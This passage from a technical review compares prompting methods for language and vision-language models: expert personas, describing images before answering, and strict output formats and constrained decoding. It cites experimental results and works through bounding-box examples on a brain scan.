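Any change of wording can alter an answer, so the effect of a role needs to be compared with the effect of rewording. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models tested, answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases. Roles therefore affect answers more than rewording alone does, though more variation doesn't mean better answers.

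Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results for expert roles in a later study, *Principled Personas*, which tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of role, an expert role improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Still, with very specialised roles, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many.

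Narrow roles, which another language model wrote after reading the question, gave significant gains on average. Broad and hand-written expert roles had no significant average effect. One narrow role, an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", names the topic of the mathematics question. Part of the gain may therefore come from that hint, which a developer could give without any role.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also added details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case, which takes the lowest score among twelve names or six colours on each task. A typical name does much less damage, but such details also lowered accuracy on average. Some of the loss could come from answers in an unexpected form, because the researchers used fixed text patterns to extract them. Telling the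 model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having it revise an answer it first gave without a role, helped only models with at least 70 billion parameters.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026) covers six models and reports that expert roles lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU, the collection from which Zheng and colleagues drew their questions. Short roles lowered it less than long ones. On a test of open-ended answers, long expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories, most of all in extracting information from text. For questions with one right answer, then, the average effect of an expert role seems to be close to zero, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the model, the task and the wording.

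### Open-ended answers

Answers to open-ended questions change more. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions, using four prompts for each. The first prompt had no role, and the second had a general expert role. For the third, a program picked the one of 38 roles whose description was most similar to the question. For the fourth, a language model chose from a shortlist of roles similar to the question. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told which prompt had produced each answer, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows the scores for four of these qualities and the average of all six.

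| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 | 4.349 |
| Role chosen from a shortlist | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

The averages barely differ, but every kind of role raises depth and lowers clarity. Choosing the role more carefully raised the average slightly but did not remove this trade-off. Roles did best on requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain, and worst on requests for an explanation. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a model acting as judge may score answers higher for sounding professional, so the depth scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

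In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four sizes of Qwen3.5. They took real requests in which a user had assigned a role and wrote a second version of each without the role. Both versions included the same added rules, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words. With the role, seven of the eight models scored 1 to 20 points higher out of 100 for expert depth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score stayed level.

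The share of answers that obeyed all the rules fell in every model, by 17 to 30 percentage points. This is the more worrying result for structured output, and the more reliable one, because software checked the rules. Ji and colleagues also found that longer answers didn't explain the fall. The losses were largest for rules about the content of an answer and smaller for rules about its outer structure. This suggests that adding a role to a grounding prompt would break the JSON format less often than a rule such as "one entry per area". But a list of boxes leaves far less room for elaboration than an essay, so the losses would probably be smaller.

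Roles also led to more unsupported detail, most often statistics and the names of people or institutions. This effect disappeared once Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length, which suggests that the role mainly made models write more, giving them more chances to invent something. A model asked to mark findings on a scan would also draw a box for any finding it invented.

The clearest evidence on how a role affects willingness to answer comes from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, where a cautious "Safety Monitor" role made models refuse harmful requests more often on every benchmark, by 17.7% on one of them. A radiologist role might make a model more willing to interpret a scan, or it might make the model recommend a doctor instead of drawing a box.

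### Roles on image tasks

All of these tests used text alone. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested personas on images, but the personas were people with impaired sight or hearing, not experts. In one experiment, 14 VLMs named the object in a photograph. Blurring the photographs made every model do worse, but leaving them sharp and telling the model that it had poor eyesight didn't change recognition. Even when told that their impairment was at the most severe level, where people can only guess, the models named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly, although they reported less confidence.

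Chen also examined the internal activity of three open models. A simple classifier could identify the object from this activity equally well with and without the persona, whereas actually blurring the image removed much of that information. If a persona can't reduce the visual information in a model, a radiologist role is unlikely to add any, though this is an inference from the opposite case. An expert role could still help a model make better use of the information it already has.

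Explicit facts in a persona had more effect. Chen gave models the eye-chart result, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis of each of 56 real people with low vision, and asked the models to copy sentences in ever smaller print as that person would. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped within one line of the stated eye-chart result for 50 of the 56. But some of these people read worse than their eye-chart result suggests, for instance because of damage to the centre of the retina. The models largely failed to infer this from the diagnosis and followed the eye-chart result instead. Likewise, an explicit instruction about what to report may have more effect than calling the model a radiologist.

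Asking a model to answer as an expert may not even change its vocabulary. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that asks a VLM to name the kind of expert who would know about the main object in an image, then describe the object as that expert. For a picture of an anchor, one answer was "a black anchor with a yellow rope", which needs no expertise.

The direct evidence on role-play for drawing bounding boxes on medical scans comes from Li and colleagues. Asking the model to answer as a senior neuroradiologist helped the largest Qwen2.5-VL model but badly hurt the second largest.

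### The brain scan with a radiologist

A developer who wants an expert answer might rewrite the plain request like this:

> You are an experienced neuroradiologist. Mark every area of this scan that you are highly confident is a lesion, tumour or infarct. Answer in JSON, with one entry per area: {"box": [x1, y1, x2, y2], "label": "what it is"}. If there is no such area, answer only: none.

An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The new prompt adds a role, medical terms and a threshold for reporting. One of the starting prompts in Li and colleagues' automatic search for better wording combined the same three changes. It also dropped the instruction for scans with no abnormality, which could lead a model to draw a box on a healthy brain. If such a prompt scores better or worse than the plain request, the difference may be due entirely to changes other than the role.

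The role on its own could change which areas the model reports. The model might leave out harmless signs of age, or add a minor finding that a specialist would mention. The role gives the model little reason to draw edges more precisely, but it might change where the model places the boundary of an abnormality. Suppose the true box is [100, 100, 200, 200] and the model, playing a radiologist, includes 15 pixels of swelling on every side. Its box is then [85, 85, 215, 215], which covers 16,900 square pixels, and the IoU is 10,000 / 16,900 = 0.59. That passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75, even if a radiologist would consider the box reasonable.

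The medical terms "lesion, tumour or infarct" specify what to look for, which could help the model find a faint infarct, but they also narrow the request. They may not cover a malformed blood vessel or a build-up of fluid, which "looks abnormal" does. NOVA includes 281 rare conditions, so a short list of common ones could easily do more harm than good.

The threshold should reduce the number of boxes, which helps on a healthy scan. It can raise average precision only if it removes a wrong box that ranked above a correct one. If the model ranks its boxes by confidence and the threshold removes only those at the bottom of the list, average precision can't rise, because the boxes above them keep their precision and the list may lose a real lesion. In the earlier example with two lesions and a wrong box ranked second, average precision was 0.83. Removing the wrong box raises it to 1, but removing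 both the wrong box and the correct box below it lowers it to 0.5.

A developer can separate the effects of the role, the terms and the threshold by writing all eight combinations of them, keeping the rest of the prompt identical, and running each prompt on the same scans. Four pairs of these prompts differ only in the role, and the average difference in results within those pairs is the effect of the role. The same calculation works for the terms and the threshold. The eight prompts also show whether one part changes the effect of another, for instance whether "highly confident" removes more boxes when the model plays a radiologist.

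Testing several paraphrases of the plain request would show how much the boxes move with wording alone. Testing an irrelevant role, such as an experienced librarian, would show whether expertise matters. If the librarian role changes the score as much as the radiologist role does, medical skill is not the explanation. Detecting small differences takes many scans. Even with 906 scans and one result per scan, a difference of less than about two percentage points could easily be chance if the role changes one result in ten from right to wrong or the reverse.

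Besides the score, the developer should count refusals, unreadable answers, answers of "none" and boxes per scan. For lesions that the model finds under both prompts, comparing the mean IoU shows whether the role improved the placement of the box edges. If the role changes the number of boxes but not that IoU, it has changed what the model reports without changing how precisely it draws the boxes.

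## Visual description: putting what is seen into words first

Visual-description prompting has a model describe visual content before it answers. As in chain-of-thought prompting, the answer then depends on the earlier text, but that text is description rather than reasoning. Researchers have tried three kinds of description. A feature list describes what the target should look like, and a language model can write it without seeing the image. An image description covers what is in the specific image. A boxed list names the objects in the image and gives the coordinates of each.

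Only the boxed list includes the coordinates that a grounding answer needs, and it has the best grounding results. Feature lists and image descriptions are older, and most of the evidence on them comes from object naming and caption matching.

### Feature lists and random words

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, worked with CLIP, the model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each category. Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 for useful features for recognising each category in a photo, such as a hen's beak and feathers. CLIP then compared the image with one text per feature, and the score of a category c for an image x was the average:

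s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) × Σ φ(d, x), summed over the features d in D(c).

Here D(c) is the category's feature list and φ(d, x) is how well feature d fits the image. The method picks the category with the highest score. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.0% with the smallest CLIP model tested. GPT-3 was given only the category name, so it sometimes described the wrong thing. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, it described a wasp.

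Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, got almost the same gain by replacing the features with random words and strings of characters, so the gain did not come mainly from the features. Across eight datasets, average accuracy was 57.3% with plain names, 58.56% with GPT-3's features and 58.57% with the random text. Averaging over many slightly different texts evidently gives a steadier estimate of a category, regardless of their content. The gain also depended on the baseline. When every text began with "A photo of a", GPT-3's features raised accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.1 points.

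However, accuracy fell to 55.0%, below the result for plain names, when Roth and colleagues gave categories the wrong features by swapping whole feature lists between them.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, found a way to use the meaning of the feature texts to improve classification. They left the category name out of the texts, so that repeating the name could not raise accuracy, and took CLIP's few most likely categories for each image. They then picked features that, on sample images, fitted one of these categories and not the others. For example, "sailing through the air" separates an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" fits both. On satellite images, accuracy was 49.9% with the selected features and 43.3% with those the language model had assigned. On birds, it was 53.8% and 51.8%.

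Here CLIP returns a label but no location, so these results apply to grounding only by analogy. They suggest that a list of features helps if it distinguishes the target from whatever the model might confuse it with. For example, "a bright area" is a poor description of a lesion on a scan where healthy structures are also bright.

### Describing the image before deciding

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, used a method they called "description then decision", which adds two sentences to the question: "First, describe the image information relevant to the question. Then, provide your answer." They tested it on Winoground, which has 400 pairs of images whose captions use the same words in a different order. A pair counts as correct only if the model matches both items.

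GPT-4V's score for choosing the right caption rose from 69.3% to 75.3%, and its score for choosing the right image rose from 46.3% to 68.8%. It made every choice correctly for 58.8% of pairs, up from 39.3%. Wu and colleagues noticed that it sometimes described an image correctly but then answered wrongly, so they asked for the description in one request and the decision in the next. This raised the caption score further, to 79.5%. GPT-4, using the descriptions instead of the images, scored 78.8% when it first analysed the two options, so the descriptions contained most of the information the task needed.

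GPT-4V was weaker at judging position. In the best version, it chose correctly in 80% of all pairs but in only 9 of the 16 that depended on an object's own point of view. Sixteen pairs is a small sample, and GPT-4V is long out of date.

Later work measured what a description leaves out. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, wrote 33,027 multiple-choice questions about images and had a language model answer them from captions alone. Models that were nearly equal at answering questions about images scored up to 32% lower when judged by their captions. Better captions can retain much of the needed information. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model correctly answered over 75% of a set of visual reasoning questions using captions from the larger Qwen2.5-VL models. Neither test asked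 for a bounding box. In description prompting, the model can still see the image, so an omission does less damage than in these tests.

### Chain-of-Caption: a list of objects with boxes

*Chain-of-Caption* (Pang and Oh, 2026) tested descriptions directly on visual grounding, using one unchanged VLM, M, for every step. Let I be the image, T the request, and p an instruction to list objects, and let + mean joining two texts.

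1. The model lists five objects in the image, each with a short description and a box: g = M(I, p).
2. It reads the list together with the request and predicts a box for the target: b = M(I, g + T).
3. A program crops the image to that box, and the model says whether the crop matches the request: a = M(crop(I, b), T).
4. If a is "yes", b is the answer. If a is "no", the model captions the crop, c = M(crop(I, b)), and the program adds the failed box and its caption to the list: g becomes g + (b, c).
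5. The model predicts again from the longer list, and the loop continues until it accepts a crop or reaches a limit on tries.

One example list includes a man in a green shirt, a man in grey shorts behind him, an elephant and an orange truck. Suppose the request is for the man in grey shorts, but the model boxes the man in the green shirt. If it rejects the crop, the list gains a second entry for a man in a green shirt, which can prompt the model to search elsewhere in the image.

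Pang and Oh also tested parts of the procedure separately. The table shows the accuracy of NVILA-8B, an open model, on RefCOCO at three IoU thresholds.

| What the model works from | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 82.3 | 39.8 | 4.2 |
| Object descriptions without boxes | 80.0 | 41.1 | 4.1 |
| Object descriptions with boxes | 75.9 | 61.4 | 27.2 |
| The same boxes drawn on the image | 80.5 | 43.6 | 3.4 |
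| A crop around its own first guess | 68.7 | 32.7 | 11.1 |
| Full Chain-of-Caption | 83.0 | 68.4 | 32.5 |

Descriptions without boxes barely changed the results. Adding boxes to them raised accuracy at the 0.7 threshold by 20 points, but accuracy at 0.5 was 6 points lower than with the request alone. The model therefore placed fewer boxes roughly correctly, but far more of them fit closely. Of the boxes that reached 0.5, 48% also reached 0.7 with the request alone, compared with 81% with the boxed list and 82% with the full procedure. On these figures, the list accounts for nearly all of the closer fit, while checking and retrying mostly recover objects that the model missed with the list alone.

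Pang and Oh do not explain the loss at the 0.5 threshold. A list of five objects may leave out the target, and the model may then choose a listed object instead. Accuracy rose as they lengthened the list and levelled off at about five objects. The loss also appeared on RefCOCOg and on RefCOCO+, where even the full procedure scored 2 points below the plain request. It did not appear on Ref-L4, a newer set with much longer requests, where boxed descriptions raised accuracy at 0.5 from 66.4% to 68.4%.

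The larger NVILA-15B gained more, and its accuracy on Ref-L4 at the 0.7 threshold rose from 27.0% to 62.9%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B could not produce the list reliably. It changed format between answers and left out boxes, so Pang and Oh report only its results with the plain request. On RefCOCO it scored 87.9%, 78.2% and 44.9%, higher at every threshold than NVILA-8B with the whole procedure.

That comparison limits what we can conclude from the gains. NVILA-8B placed 82% of its boxes roughly correctly but only 4% almost exactly, which suggests a systematic fault in how it draws boxes. The list may correct that fault, and a model without the fault might gain much less. The procedure is also slower because it needs at least three model calls per request and three more for each retry. A developer with a choice of models would probably do better to change the model first.

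### Why numbers can help where adjectives do not

The phrase "the man in grey shorts" can identify an object without specifying the edges of its box, as can a passage of reasoning. Once the list contains a box for that man, the digits of that box become much more probable in the answer, and the model can copy them or adjust them slightly. Copying can still fail, as it did in the earlier experiment with a numbered list of boxes.

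Something about listing must lead to better boxes. The same model drew the boxes in the list, so copying them can't alone explain the closer fit. Drawing several boxes at once might help the model decide where one object ends and its neighbour begins, or a request for a list might resemble its training more closely than a request for one object. Pang and Oh tested neither idea, but a list of boxes without descriptions, or a list from a different image, would have helped to distinguish them.

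A list may also help the model choose among candidates. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B boxed the wrong object. In 81% of these cases, the box covered another object that annotators had marked. The figure was 34% when the model found the right object but misjudged its extent. So in most wrong-object errors, the model confuses the target with a real object nearby, which a list can name and distinguish from the target.

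The form of the description seems to matter as much as its content. Drawing the boxes on the image did little for NVILA-8B, although they were the same boxes as in the text. *Graph-of-Mark* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for descriptions of how objects relate, such as a plant being above an oven. Gemma-3-4B received these relations either as text or as labelled arrows on the image. The arrows led to higher accuracy, by up to 10 points, and adding the text to them brought a modest further gain. The text contained no coordinates, and the models answered with words or the number of an object. One plausible explanation is that written boxes help most when the answer is itself a written box.

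Some developers train a model to describe the image before it reasons. *SpatialThinker* (2025) describes a model that first writes a JSON list of objects, bounding boxes and relations, and whose training rewarded accurate boxes. Its prompt also states the image's width and height to help the model keep its coordinates inside the frame. Anyone can add that line to a prompt, though it may have less effect on a model without this training.

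### Text maps of a room

*Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduces TRACE, a prompt that uses coordinates to answer spatial questions about videos filmed while walking through a room. Before answering, the model writes a text map containing the shape of the room and a coordinate system, the path of the camera, and a register of objects. The register lists each object's description, the time it first appears, its estimated position in metres and its relation to nearby objects. The model then answers with the map as part of its input, as it does with the reasoning passage in chain-of-thought.

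The table shows average scores on VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about indoor scenes. Some questions are multiple-choice, and others ask for a number, such as a distance.

| Prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 52.6 | 36.3 | 39.8 |
| Chain-of-thought | 53.7 | 29.8 | 37.5 |
| Object map on a 10 × 10 grid | 59.7 | 35.5 | 36.9 |
| TRACE | 60.2 | 39.4 | 41.4 |

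TRACE was the only one of these prompts that helped all three models. For Gemini 3 Pro, however, a prompt that splits the question into smaller ones without using a map achieved most of TRACE's gain, reaching 59.5.

It is also unclear how much the coordinates contributed. In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the map and then answered from the text alone. Leaving out the register of objects lowered its average from 31.1 to 25.9, mainly because it could no longer judge object sizes. On questions about absolute distance, where positions in metres should help most, its score rose from 21.7 to 28.8 without them, probably because its estimated positions were poor enough to mislead it.

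The quality of the map depends on the model that writes it. When Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the map and answered from it, substituting Qwen2.5-VL-72B hurt performance more at the writing stage than at the answering stage. Writing the map in a separate request does not always help, although a separate request did help with GPT-4V's descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 38.9 when it wrote the map and answered in one request, but 32.9 when it received its finished map as extra context, which was lower than the 37.6 it scored in the same test when asked the question directly.

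Even with a correct map, a model still has to do arithmetic. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tested models on spatial questions posed entirely in text. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes correctly matched objects across two views but then miscalculated the offset between them. Grounding requires less arithmetic because the box in the list can serve directly as the answer.

### When the description is wrong

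A false description can hurt performance more than a true one helps, as the swapped feature lists showed for CLIP. Zhang's finding that models follow their own false statements while reasoning is consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues tested captions separately from reasoning. They put false captions before spatial questions, such as the caption "This is an image where the cat is to the left of the sofa" when the cat was on the right. Accuracy fell substantially in open models and less in closed ones, and they report a similar pattern for bounding boxes on RefCOCOg. Adding a warning to the prompt that the caption might be wrong recovered part of the lost accuracy. Correct captions raised accuracy.

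Closed models often detected the conflict between the image and the caption but did not always resolve it in favour of the image. One called a cooler a "bucket" to fit the caption. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models tend to follow relevant text over the image when the two disagree, and that this tendency is strongest in open models.

This can happen even when a model generally gives images more weight than text. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) predicts whether a model will follow an image or conflicting text, based on the strength of the evidence in each and a fixed bias towards one of them. As an invented example, suppose that a model gives images one and a half times the weight of text. A faint lesion is evidence of strength 1 that the abnormality is on the left, and a flat statement is evidence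 of strength 2 that it is on the right. The image then counts for 1.5 and the text for 2, so the model places the abnormality on the right. Descriptions should therefore mislead most when the target is hard to see, which is also when a developer is most likely to want a description.

Barua and colleagues treat image and text as separate sources of evidence. A description written by the model itself repeats the model's own reading of the image, including any mistakes, so it is not a separate source. If the model counts the description as further evidence, it becomes more confident without any new information.

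### The brain scan, described with and without coordinates

A description without coordinates adds one sentence to the plain request:

> Describe what you see in this scan, including anything that looks abnormal and where it is. Then answer in JSON, with one entry per area: {"box": [x1, y1, x2, y2], "label": "what it is"}. If there is no such area, end with: none.

The version with coordinates asks for a list and, like SpatialThinker's prompt, gives the size of the image:

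> This scan is 512 pixels wide and 512 pixels high. List up to five structures or areas that stand out, normal or abnormal. For each, write a short description and its box as x1, y1, x2, y2 in pixels. Then answer in JSON, with one entry per abnormal area: {"box": [x1, y1, x2, y2], "label": "what it is"}. If there is no such area, end with: none.

Suppose again that the only lesion is at [100, 100, 200, 200]. With the first prompt, the model might describe a bright, rounded area in the upper left of the image. This description is true, but it fits a box at [60, 60, 160, 160] just as well, and that box's IoU with the lesion is only 3,600 / 16,400 = 0.22.

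With the second prompt, the list might include "bright, rounded area: 104, 98, 205, 203". If the model copies this box into its answer, the overlap is 96 × 100 = 9,600 square pixels and the union is 11,005, so the IoU is 0.87 and the box passes at a threshold of 0.75. If the box in the list is 40 pixels too far left and too high, the model may copy that error too.

The list can also cause false alarms. The fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain are bright on some kinds of scan, and a model that has just listed one as a "bright area" may then report it as a lesion. On a healthy scan, any entry could become a false alarm, so the prompt says "up to five" and allows normal structures. The scoring program should read only the JSON at the end, or it will count the boxes around healthy structures as findings.

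## Strict constraints: rules on the form and content of an answer

Strict-constraint prompting adds rules to the prompt that the answer must follow, such as "answer only in JSON" or "use only the numbers given". Developers use such rules mostly so that another program can read the answer, and sometimes to stop the model from adding unrequested content. Researchers disagree about whether the rules make answers worse. Their evidence comes from text tasks, mostly mathematics and logic puzzles. None of the experiments below asked a model for a bounding box, so applying their results to visual grounding is an inference.

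### Requests, rules and blocked tokens

Part of the disagreement arose because people use the word "constraint" for three different things.

A format instruction asks for an answer in JSON or a similar format, often with a schema that lists the required fields and the type of value in each. The plain request for the brain scan already includes a format instruction. The model usually follows the instruction, but nothing forces it to.

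A rule on content or reasoning limits what the model may report or how it may reach its answer, such as "report at most three areas" or "do not use outside knowledge". The model can fail to follow such a rule, or apply it where it makes no sense.

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model generates its answer, rather than through the prompt. Before the model writes each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid answer and blocks all the others. The model then cannot break the format, but its answer can still be wrong. Companies that sell access to closed models offer this as a setting, often called "structured output". An older setting, JSON mode, is meant to produce valid JSON but doesn't guarantee any particular fields.

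### What blocking tokens does to the right answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that blocking tokens cannot by itself make the right answer less likely, as long as certain conditions hold. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning that the model has already written, and s₁ to sₙ the tokens of the final answer. At step t, Zₜ is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. The program sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and divides the others by Zₜ, so that they add up to 1 again. For an allowed token,

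P_C(sₜ | x, R, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | x, R, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / Zₜ.

Multiplying over all the tokens of the right answer Y* gives

P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

Each Z is above 0 and at most 1, so dividing by their product never lowers the probability. The conclusion also holds for a model that always writes its most probable token, because blocking removes only competitors of the right token.

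Suppose an answer is two tokens long. The model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and the program allows both, so Z₁ is 1. After A, the model completes the right answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks the format, so Z₂ is 0.8. Constrained decoding raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

Now suppose that after B the model completes a valid but wrong answer with probability 0.1 and otherwise breaks the format. Without constrained decoding, this wrong answer has a probability of 0.05. With it, the model must complete a valid answer after B, so the wrong answer's probability also rises to 0.50. A developer who instead discarded invalid answers and asked again would get the right answer 0.40 / 0.45 = 89% of the time. Constrained decoding raises the accuracy of a single attempt, as the proof shows, but it also turns many detectable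 format errors into validly formatted wrong answers.

The proof has other limits. It compares two runs with the same prompt, so it doesn't cover any harm done by asking for JSON. It also holds the reasoning fixed. Nguyen and colleagues show that constraining the reasoning too, such as by making the model reason inside a JSON field, can help or hurt. Finally, the proof assumes that the program allows the right answer in the form the model would write it. Models often wrap JSON in a code fence, a pair of markers that chat programs use to display code. A program that allows only a bare JSON object blocks the opening marker, so the guarantee no longer covers an answer that a developer would have accepted.

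In experiments with open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 90.4% to 93.9% when it reasoned freely and the program constrained only the final JSON answer. Some of the larger gains are weak evidence of improved correctness. With reasoning inside JSON, Gemma2-9B rose from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of its unconstrained answers had counted as readable. The researchers treated JSON inside a code fence as a failure, although a developer could remove the fence with one line of code.

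The program can also enforce facts about the answer that the developer knows in advance. In the Last Letter task, the model joins the last letters of four names, so the answer must have exactly four letters. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% with only the JSON format enforced and 71.0% with the four-letter requirement added. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya"; with the requirement, it wrote "oyaa". A known length is unusually helpful, though, because it catches the kind of error models make on this task, such as dropping a letter.

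### The dispute over structured output

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five then-current models. It compared free text with JSON mode, format instructions in the prompt, and a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer to the required format. On reasoning tasks, accuracy generally fell as the format became stricter. JSON mode usually did worst, while the two-step method stayed close to free text.

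Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model therefore answered before it wrote any reasoning, so the comparison was in effect between answering with and without chain-of-thought.

On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of labels, Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode was competitive with the other formats and sometimes beat them. It substantially improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy in choosing among 49 possible diagnoses, perhaps because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list. So even in the original study, the harm depended on how much the task needed written reasoning.

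Kurt replied the same year in *Say What You Mean*, writing for .txt, a company that develops structured-generation software. He objected that the prompts were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model that it must "use the tool", but didn't say which tool, mention JSON or list the fields. He also showed how much the measured accuracy depended on the method used to read the answers. For one set of free-text answers that Tam and colleagues had recorded from Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model they had used to read the answers, and 61% with a few looser patterns.

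When Kurt reran the tasks with better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three: 78% versus 77% on GSM8K, 77% versus 73% on Last Letter, and 44% versus 41% on a task about tracking swapped objects. The four-point difference on Last Letter is only six of 150 questions, and his program also required a four-letter answer, which helps for the reason given above. The rerun is good evidence that the prompt caused the large losses on Last Letter, but weak evidence that structured output improves reasoning.

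*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, on dylancastillo.co, reports that Gemini scored 97.15% on the swapped-objects task in free text and 86.18% with an enforced JSON schema.

### Most of the loss comes from the prompt

Both sides had mostly compared set-ups that differed in both prompt and decoding. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) varied the two separately. It tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The "format tax" is a model's accuracy in free text minus its accuracy in the required format.

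Each open model was tested on three reasoning tasks in every format, with and without constrained decoding, for a total of 144 comparisons. The format had a statistically significant effect in 76 of them, and 72 of those effects were losses. Mathematics had the most losses, with 40 significant ones in 48 comparisons. On graduate-level science questions, most effects were too small to tell from chance.

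Asking for the format in the prompt lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. In most of the 39 cases with a significant effect, the prompt alone was enough to produce it, and only 3 appeared solely with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding raised the share of answers in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the share of correct answers fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

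That extra loss doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't apply to this test. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer even if its format was wrong, so constrained decoding gained nothing from repairing the format. The constraint also applied to the model's reasoning, which was in a field of the same output. Blocking tokens helps when an answer would otherwise be unreadable, but it can slightly disturb reasoning that has to fit inside the format.

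Asking for a format also changed how much the models wrote. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the format changed the output's length most. This is consistent with models cutting their reasoning short to fill in the fields, but a difficult question could also cause both the change in length and the error.

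Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average when the prompt asked for a format without constrained decoding. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. So the loss isn't inevitable, but four closed models are too few to show what prevents it.

However, constrained decoding lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 59 points on mathematics problems answered in XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. This did not happen in JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training covered structured output only in JSON. Developers who use constrained decoding are therefore safer with a format that the model is likely to have seen in training.

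### Large schemas and small models

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested whether the loss of accuracy comes from the format or from a longer prompt. In one prompt, Fan requested a JSON object with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. In a second, Fan requested the same analysis in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy on 100 competition mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

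| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request to think step by step | 89.3 | 88.7 | 62.3 |
| Detailed instructions, answer in prose | 89.0 | 80.7 | 53.7 |
| Same instructions, answer in a large JSON schema | 88.7 | 52.5 | 34.3 |

Detailed instructions alone lowered the two weaker models' scores by 8 to 9 points, and the JSON schema lowered them by another 19 to 28. Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning draw on the same limited capacity, and that only a model with capacity to spare can handle both.

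Most of Haiku's loss, however, came from the limit of 2,048 output tokens. Haiku reached this limit on 49% of its JSON answers, which left many of them incomplete. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the lower limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its loss is better evidence for Fan's explanation.

Haiku and GPT-4o-mini scored much higher with a small schema than with a large one. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 55.3% with the large schema in the same experiment. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with the small schema and 36.3% with the large one. This may explain why Lee and colleagues found no format tax for Haiku, since their schemas were small and they allowed 8,192 tokens. But a schema with only an answer field left no room for reasoning, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from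 56.3% to 17.0%.

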